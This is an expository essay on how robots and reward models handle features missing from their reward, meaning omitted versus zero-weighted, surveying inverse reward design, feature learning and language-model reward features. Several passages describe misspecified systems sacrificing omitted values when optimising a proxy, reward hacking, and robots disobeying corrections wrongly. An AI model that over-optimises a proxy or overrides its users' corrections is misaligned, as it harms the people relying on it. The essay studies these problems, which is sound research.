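Suppose we had given the first robot a probability of 100 per cent that the vase feature has a weight of 0. The other two possible weights would have had probabilities of zero, which stay zero whatever we multiply them by. The robot would then have made the same predictions and choices as the second robot. Leaving a feature out is therefore equivalent to being certain that its weight is zero, and no evidence can change that certainty.

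"Zero weight" can describe two different states of a learning agent. A weight fixed at zero has the same effect as leaving the feature out permanently, whereas an estimate of zero can change at the first correction. Economists distinguish assigning probability zero to something from being unaware of it by what a person can think about, but an agent that only updates its weights behaves the same in both cases. The difference between a fixed zero and a missing feature matters mainly to the engineer, who can unfix a weight by changing one number but needs some way of measuring a missing feature before she can add it.

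*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) used simulations to compare robots whose models of a person's values had too many features with robots whose models had too few. A noisily rational person gave orders, and each robot inferred her weights from them and then did what it calculated she would want, even if that meant disobeying. Robots with extra, irrelevant features still learned to do better than a robot that followed every order. Robots with missing features sometimes did worse than the obedient robot, and they disobeyed more than they should have, much as the second robot dismisses its owner's correction. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

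A robot may be able to detect that it lacks a feature without identifying which one. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders. For each order, it checked whether weights inferred from that order alone would lead it to choose what the person had ordered. With the right features they nearly always should, so frequent failures suggest that the robot lacks a feature and should keep obeying. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) describes a robot that responds to a similar sign by trying to learn a new feature.

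### Optimising an incomplete reward

The second robot endangers the vase by ignoring it. A more powerful optimiser could do more harm by sacrificing what its reward function omits to get more of what the function includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which this must eventually happen.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. She gives a robot a "proxy" reward that includes only J of them (J < L). Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The robot keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level.

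The example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each attribute is at 5. If the proxy reward includes only revenue and engagement, the robot raises each to about 7.1 and leaves nothing for the other two, so the total is 14.1.

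The loss stops there because well-being is squared, so a negative level would use up resources too. The main theorem assumes instead that lowering an attribute always frees resources for others. It also requires two conditions. The first is that, for any given level of utility, sufficiently large changes to the world in any direction lead to a state that is either impossible or below that level. (In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact.) The second is that some attribute left out of the proxy can fall far enough. If both hold, optimising any fixed proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below the given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot optimises it.

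The first condition excludes some simple cases. If the robot can always exchange one unit of well-being for one unit of revenue, and the person always values the two equally, the exchanges never change the total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds if utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, each extra unit of any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Many weighted sums with diminishing returns meet these requirements.

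The theorem applies equally whether the proxy omits well-being or gives it a weight of zero. In both cases the proxy stays the same when well-being falls, so the robot has no reason to protect it. The designer may have understood well-being but left it out because it was hard to measure.

The first of three remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to make the robot keep every unmentioned attribute at its present level, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that it is hard to stop a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

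The second remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot may destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, because then she should switch it off immediately. But if the robot wastes nothing and makes only small changes between her interventions, she can name the J attributes that would currently give her the most utility for the resources they use, and update the list as the world changes. This guarantees some improvement, though not the best possible result.

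The third remedy combines the other two. At each step, the proxy includes the attribute that gives the most utility for the resources it uses and the attribute that gives the least. The robot trades some of the second for more of the first and keeps everything else fixed. Under further assumptions about the shapes of the utility and resource functions, this leads to the best feasible state.

In the last two remedies, the person always knows how much each of the L attributes currently matters to her. These remedies therefore help someone who left a known attribute out of the robot's reward function, but not someone who hasn't thought of the attribute.

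Later work on the gap between proxies and goals includes a formal definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues and research by Gao and colleagues on the effects of optimising a proxy harder, both cited in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). But research on what a robot should infer from instructions that don't mention a feature is more relevant to the difference between omitting the feature and giving it zero weight.

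### Lava that the designer never considered

A designer may leave a feature out of a reward function only because she didn't have it in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so she chooses weights that work well for those. The robot then comes across lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, and if it follows the function as written, it may drive into the lava.

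"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the one Alice intended. The robot infers which intended rewards would have made her function a good choice for the terrain she was considering. That terrain had no lava, so a large penalty for lava, no penalty and even a bonus would all have produced the same behaviour there. The robot should therefore be unsure about the weight on lava, whatever Alice wrote. But it can be fairly confident about the weight on grass, because a different one would have changed the route.

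Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot more careful, since a robot that maximises expected reward acts only on the average weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible weights. This would also make our two delivery robots behave differently before anyone corrected them. The first robot's worst case is a weight of −5, which makes the direct route worth 3 less than the longer one, so it would go round the vase from the start. The second robot has no hypothesis on which the vase matters, so its worst case is no worse than its average.

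The simulated training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava, while the test maps were 5 per cent lava. The robot that inferred Alice's intentions went into the lava much less often than the one that took her reward literally. In the first tests, it had a feature for lava. In a harder version, it had no such feature and received only 50 numbers from its sensors for each patch of ground. It still avoided lava, because some plausible weights on those numbers implied a penalty for ground that looked like lava. The method worked less well when the robot first had to classify each patch as dirt, grass or target.

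The harder version left out the label "lava", but the robot's numbers still distinguished lava from other terrain. The robot could compute a penalty for lava from those numbers, so by our earlier test, acquiring one is a reweighting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method can't be expected to work unless the rewards it considers include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if the robot recorded terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weights on those three numbers would represent what Alice wanted.

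Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even things Alice would have liked, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would do better if it asked her.

### "Does not matter" and "was not shown"

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person guiding a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but be unable to keep track of everything at once.

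In their model, a demonstration with features φ1 to φk has a probability proportional to

exp(β1·w1·φ1 + β2·w2·φ2 + ... + βk·wk·φk)

where βi measures how much attention the person gives to feature i. If the laptop doesn't matter, its weight is zero. If she didn't attend to it, its β is zero. The product is zero in both cases, so the demonstrations are equally likely and can't tell the robot which explanation is right.

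A language model first judges which features are relevant to the task. The robot then measures how much each relevant feature varies across the demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature steady if they are controlling it, so they probably weren't controlling a feature that varies widely. To decide what counts as wide variation, the researchers simulate demonstrators who do or don't attend to each feature. This test finds the features that need explaining but can't explain them, because a feature the person doesn't care about would also vary widely.

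The follow-up paper *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses these two steps to sort the features into three groups. If the person controlled a feature well, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations. If a feature is relevant but she didn't control it, the robot discards its estimate and treats all weights as equally plausible before it asks any questions. If the feature is irrelevant, the robot assumes a weight near zero, with more confidence the more consistently the language model answered over ten queries.

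The robot then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which she prefers. It chooses the pairs whose answers should tell it most about the weights. Most of its uncertainty is now about the relevant features she neglected, so the pairs tend to differ in those. It can also tell her which feature it is unsure about and ask her to focus on it.

The researchers tested this method in two simulated scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractors. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations and neglected one or two of the relevant features. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the method recovered the true reward better than standard preference learning by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in a scene with a stove.

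Twelve people then answered ten questions about each of two coffee-carrying tasks. Sorting the features and explaining the questions each significantly improved the learned reward, and doing both worked best. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct sorting and told the participants which four objectives mattered. The study is therefore good evidence that people can answer questions about the right features, but it doesn't test whether the robot can work out which features to ask about.

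The earlier paper had a similar study, also with 12 participants, in which people gave new demonstrations on a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it only showed what it had learned. Even when the robot named the feature, the reward got worse by 0.017 unless that feature was given more influence when learning from the new demonstrations.

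The language model's judgement is the weakest step, at least for unusual concerns. It predicts what a typical person would consider necessary, and the researchers instruct it to label a feature irrelevant if its importance is unclear. If someone has an uncommon concern, it could easily end up in the third group. The robot isn't certain that the weights in that group are zero, so her answers could still change them. But when it tells her to focus on another feature, it also assumes that she ignores the third group while answering, so it learns nothing about those weights from her answers.

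Both methods also assume that the robot starts with a list of candidate features. In the coffee scene, the list covered the tilt of the cup, its height above the table, and the distances to a person, a laptop, an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. If someone put a vase on the table, the robot would have no vase feature whose variation it could measure, so it would never ask about it.

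## Learning a new feature and then its weight

A robot that can only update its weights cannot learn about a feature it lacks, as with the vase. Some robots can also add features. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the robot first learns a new feature and then its weight, using different information from the person for each step.

### A push that fits no feature

The robot is an arm carrying a cup of coffee. It starts with a list of features, φ, and a weight for each. It plans a path over a laptop, and a person who is worried about spills pushes the arm aside. The robot then does the following:

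1. It estimates how well its present features explain the push. If they explain it well enough, the robot goes straight to step 5.
2. Otherwise, it asks the person for "feature traces". For each trace she moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. Here she starts above the laptop and stops at a distance she is comfortable with.
3. It trains a small neural network on the traces. From the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it, the network computes a level for the new feature.
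4. It adds the new feature to φ with a weight of 0.0.
5. It returns to the original push, updates its weights and plans a new path.

If we stopped the program after step 4, the arm would still carry the cup over the laptop, because a feature with zero weight doesn't change any path's total. But the robot could now compute how near the cup was to the laptop on any path, which it couldn't do before step 3. So the zero-weight description is literally true of this robot between steps 4 and 5, but not before then.

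Suppose the levels of the new feature add up to 6 along the planned path and 2 along the path implied by the push. The robot changes its weight on the feature in proportion to this difference. If each unit moves the weight by 0.5, the weight falls from 0 to −2. In the experiments, the robot updated only the weight on the feature that had changed most, which after step 4 is normally the new one. The old weights therefore kept their proportions, as they do in Dietrich and List's model.

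The robot can't learn from the traces alone whether to avoid the laptop. Someone who wanted the cup to hover above it could have given the same traces, and only her push would have differed.

The person doesn't have to put numbers on the feature either. The method assumes that the feature's level falls along each trace, apart from small mistakes, so a trace of 31 positions gives 465 pairs in which the earlier position should score higher. Unless the person says otherwise, training also pushes the feature's level towards the same high value at the start of every trace and the same low value at the end.

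Nearness to the laptop is a new dimension relative to the feature set φ. But the robot can compute it from the positions it was already recording, so if those count as the old dimensions, the robot has only changed their weights.

### How well people taught the features

The researchers themselves first taught a real robot arm six features. The robot learned simple features, such as height above the table, from only about four traces. The hardest feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, needed more traces, and even then the robot learned only that feature's general shape.

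They then tested whole reward functions. In each of three tasks, the robot already had two features and lacked a third. The true weights were 10 on the missing feature, 10 on one known feature and 0 on the other, which measured whether the cup was upright. The researchers included the cup feature to see whether the robot could learn to ignore it.

The comparison was a neural network trained to learn the reward from demonstrations of the whole task. It also had the two known features, and it received more data. The robot that first learned the missing feature came closer than the network to the true reward at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations.

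Twelve people who didn't know the method also taught three features in a simulator, where they had to drag the arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer in quality to the researchers' own than to random ones. But 11 of the 12 were men, and all had technical backgrounds. The researchers had also told them which features to teach, so the study doesn't show that someone who had just pushed the arm aside could work out which feature was missing. The researchers mention comfort as a feature that people might know about but be unable to teach.

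*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features. The person teaches each feature separately and then gives one to three demonstrations showing how to combine them. With features taught by experts, this again gave more accurate rewards than learning everything from demonstrations, although with a single simple feature the robot behaved much the same either way. With features taught by the novices in the simulator, it had no reliable advantage. One badly learned feature had earlier been useful alongside two good ones, but here the reward was built entirely from badly learned features. The comparison put the novices at a disadvantage, because the other method learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot.

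### Misfit and noise

Step 1 depends on the robot recognising that its features can't explain the push. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, add a number, β, to the noisily rational model. The robot multiplies the reward of every path by β before predicting a person's choice. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably she chooses the best path. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the weights, and treats a low value under every possible set of weights as a sign that it lacks a feature.

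Doubling β has the same effect on the predictions as doubling all the weights, so the researchers also fix the overall size of the weights. Otherwise the robot could infer from a puzzling demonstration that the person behaves reliably but hardly cares about anything.

In one illustration, the robot has features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. A perfect demonstration of keeping the cup low leads it to the right weights and the highest β. A real person's less exact demonstration also leads it to the right weights, but with a lower β. A third demonstration perfectly keeps the cup away from the person's body, but the robot has no feature for that distance. It then spreads its probability almost evenly over the possible weights, with β at its lowest values.

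When a person pushes the robot, it uses a quicker method. It calculates the least effort that would have produced the same change in the features it knows. If the person used much more effort than that, she was probably trying to change something other than those features.

But a low β can also mean that the person is clumsy. Suppose path length is the only feature in a robot's model, and the short path over the laptop scores 2 more than a detour. If β is 1, the person will choose the detour by mistake 12 per cent of the time. If she chooses at random, she will take it half the time. One detour is therefore about four times as likely if she is choosing at random, which is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the model. Five detours in a row are about 1,300 times as likely. The robot can be fairly sure by then that its model is bad, but it can't tell from β alone whether she is clumsy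 or cares about something it can't represent.

The robot can also miss the problem. Suppose it considers the possibility that she likes long paths, so that the detour scores 2 more than the short path. The chance of five detours is then 53 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if she chose at random. The robot will conclude with some confidence that she likes long paths, and β won't indicate a problem. It could discover its mistake if it took a short path that didn't cross the laptop and she didn't intervene.

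Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect it to worsen as robots consider a wider range of rewards, because some reward will nearly always fit the person's latest correction. The only remedy they see is to collect much more input from the person, since eventually no single reward will fit all of it.

How the robot should respond to a low β depends on its job. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask, while one that only receives occasional corrections could ignore those it can't explain. Ignoring them keeps the robot from learning a wrong weight but leaves the person's concern out of the reward. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* was an attempt to improve on both responses.

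### Later ways of asking

Later methods require less teaching from the person. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes a robot that shows people different movements and asks which they prefer. It uses their answers to learn both the weights of a linear reward and additional, nonlinear features. People don't have to teach the missing feature separately, but each answer then has to provide information about both the feature and its weight.

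Some of the latest work, such as the October 2026 method by Merker and colleagues for asking about neglected features, returns to learning weights and takes the list of features as given. Engineers may write the list, the robot may have learned it, or a language model may produce it from a description of the task.

Before the questions begin, the robot's weight estimates are centred on zero both for irrelevant features and for relevant ones the person neglected. They differ in precision, which is how strongly the robot holds to an estimate. Precision is zero for neglected features and normally positive for irrelevant ones, so a record of the weights alone would not distinguish the two. A feature missing from the list would have neither an estimate nor a precision.

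### Rewards without a list of features

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, use no list of features. They train neural networks to compute a reward directly from the state, meaning the positions of the robot's joints and of nearby objects. When a person demonstrates or corrects a movement, the program generates slightly altered versions of it and trains the networks to score the person's version higher. People can also rank the robot's own movements.

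Mehta and Losey compared this approach with *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* and with an older method that never adds features. Ten simulated people taught a real robot arm three tasks: staying close to a table, not passing over a laptop and keeping a cup upright. Each method received 20 demonstrations and corrections. The results table shows how well the robot with no feature list had learned each task by the end.

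| Features supplied | Table | Laptop | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Similar to both other methods | Similar to the older method, worse than feature learning | Worse than both |
| All but one | Similar to the older method, better than feature learning | Better than both | Better than both |
| None | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

The feature-learning robot received ten extra demonstrations for each missing feature. With one feature missing, the older method could only treat every correction as information about the feature it had, the distance to the goal.

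These results seem to contradict the earlier ones, in which learning the missing feature first did better than training a network on the whole reward, but the two studies used different networks and teachers. The earlier network learned only from complete demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey's also learned from corrections and compared each demonstration or correction with altered versions. In both studies, the researchers' own method did better when features were missing. We can't conclude from this that robots should always or never have a list of features. A correct list did help in Mehta and Losey's tests, since their networks did no better than the other methods when all the features were available.

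Without a list, there is no step at which the robot adds a feature. But each of Mehta and Losey's networks passes the state through two layers of units, and its last step is another weighted sum:

w1·h1(s) + w2·h2(s) + ... + wk·hk(s)

Here the features h1(s) to hk(s), which nobody chose or named, are the outputs of the last layer of units. (The network then squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1, which doesn't change how it ranks states.) If some combination of these features already tracks nearness to the laptop, training can incorporate a correction by changing only the final weights. Otherwise, it has to change the earlier layers so that the units compute something new.

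In practice, training changes all the layers together, so the network learns new features and adjusts their weights at the same time. We can still tell the two changes apart for a particular network at a particular time by checking whether any final-layer weights would have given the rewards the person wants. The distinction therefore now depends on the features the network has learned rather than on an engineer's list.

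The state also limits what the robot can learn. If it doesn't include the laptop's position, two situations that differ only in where the laptop is will get the same reward, however long the robot trains. Someone would have to give the robot a new measurement before it could learn the concern.

### Reward models for language

Developers of language models also train reward models to score responses, using people's choices between pairs of responses. In a common design, a language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called a representation. A final linear layer then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score.

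In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) separate the two parts to fit a reward model to individual users. They first learn shared features from many people's comparisons. When a new user arrives, they keep the features fixed and learn only her weights, which requires just a few of her own comparisons. In their experiments with language models, the advantage over a single reward model for everyone grew with the number of people who had provided comparisons and with how much their preferences varied. The method can also suit users whose preferences weren't in the original data.

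This is evidence that many people's differences come from the weights they give to shared features. But a preference can be new to the data without needing a new feature. Suppose the model has learned two features of recipes. The first measures how healthy a recipe is, and the second is the same measure plus 1 if the recipe contains no meat.

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Lentil salad | 4 | 5 |
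| Chicken salad | 4 | 4 |
| Omelette with eggs from caged hens | 3 | 4 |
| Omelette with free-range eggs | 3 | 4 |

The model can represent a user who cares only about avoiding meat, although neither feature alone measures whether a dish contains it. With a weight of −1 on the first feature and 1 on the second, the lentil salad scores 1 and the chicken salad 0. Changing the weights is therefore enough to add her concern to the model, even if nobody had used those weights before.

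The two features can't capture a user's concern for how hens live. Both omelettes have the same levels on these features, so they get the same score whatever her weights are. More comparisons from her won't change this while the features stay fixed.

Somebody then has to train a new feature. How hard that is depends on whether the underlying language model still represents the difference between caged and free-range hens, which the two reward features have discarded. If it does, the new feature could be computed from that representation; otherwise, training has to change the language model itself. So whether a reward model "has" a concern depends on which layer we mean.

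Which features a model learns also depends on whose comparisons it sees. Barreto and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap between a model's average error on its training data and its average error in general. If the number of people stays the same, this bound doesn't shrink to zero, however many comparisons each person provides. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a separately chosen person.

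The result is about errors in prediction, but there is a similar reason to ask many people when a concern is rare. If one person in 50 cares about how hens live, there is an 82 per cent chance that a group of ten includes nobody who does. The model would probably not learn the feature from such a group, even if its members made a thousand comparisons. A thousand people would include about 20 who care, but if each person made only one comparison, few of those 20 might see a pair of recipes in which the hens' lives mattered.

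Learned features also have no names. Barreto and colleagues note that a person may not know the features behind her own preferences. If her weight on the fourteenth feature rises from zero, we may have no idea what she has come to care about.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes asking people about particular features as well as about whole options. Their answers are easier to interpret because the questions specify the features in advance. But the paper points out that people may have no preferences about particular features. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour or size. The questions also can't cover a feature that nobody has thought of.

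### Unlimited empty columns

Some statistical models start with room for every feature they will ever need. The best known is the Indian buffet process, which Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2005. They imagined customers at an endless buffet, each of whom takes some dishes that earlier customers chose and perhaps some that nobody has tried.

We can use it to model people's concerns. Each person is a row in a table and each concern is a column. A cell is 1 if the person has the concern and 0 if not. The first person has a random number of concerns, with mean α. The nth person has each existing concern with a probability equal to the number of earlier people who have it, divided by n. She also has a random number of new concerns, with mean α/n.

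If α is 2, the first person has two concerns on average. The second shares each of those with a probability of one half and adds one new concern on average. The tenth adds 0.2 on average, so there is an 18 per cent chance that she has a concern that none of the first nine had. The ten people together have about 5.9 different concerns on average, but the table always has infinitely many more columns containing only zeros.

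This method puts the zero-weight rewriting into practice. When the tenth person turns out to have a new concern, we start using an empty column, in which everyone before her did have a zero. We don't have to enlarge the table or replace the model. The modeller can calculate how likely the next person is to have a new concern, without guessing the number of concerns in advance.

But an empty column doesn't represent any particular concern. If we swap two empty columns, the table stays the same, so nothing in it makes one the column for suffering and the other the column for beauty. An empty column also has no levels. To calculate how much a concern with suffering would change someone's ranking of two farms, we need to know how much suffering there is on each, and the model doesn't assign levels to a column until someone uses it. The robot in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, by contrast,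 could compute its new feature's levels before it gave the feature a nonzero weight.

So the zeros that the first nine people have in the tenth person's column don't show whether any of them had considered her concern. Before she arrived, the model had room for another column but didn't specify what it would represent. Like the patient who allows for "none of the above", the model can give a probability that something new will turn up without specifying what it will be.

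The rest of the model determines what can fill a column. Bobu and colleagues mention a 2013 method by Choi and Kim that infers features and rewards together, using a Bayesian model of this general "nonparametric" kind, which doesn't fix the number of features beforehand. They also describe an earlier method, by Levine, Popović and Koltun, that joins simpler features with "and" to build new ones, such as "moving fast and near a person". An engineer has to supply the simpler features. If those features don't distinguish two farms that differ only in how the hens live, no combination of them will, even with unlimited empty columns.
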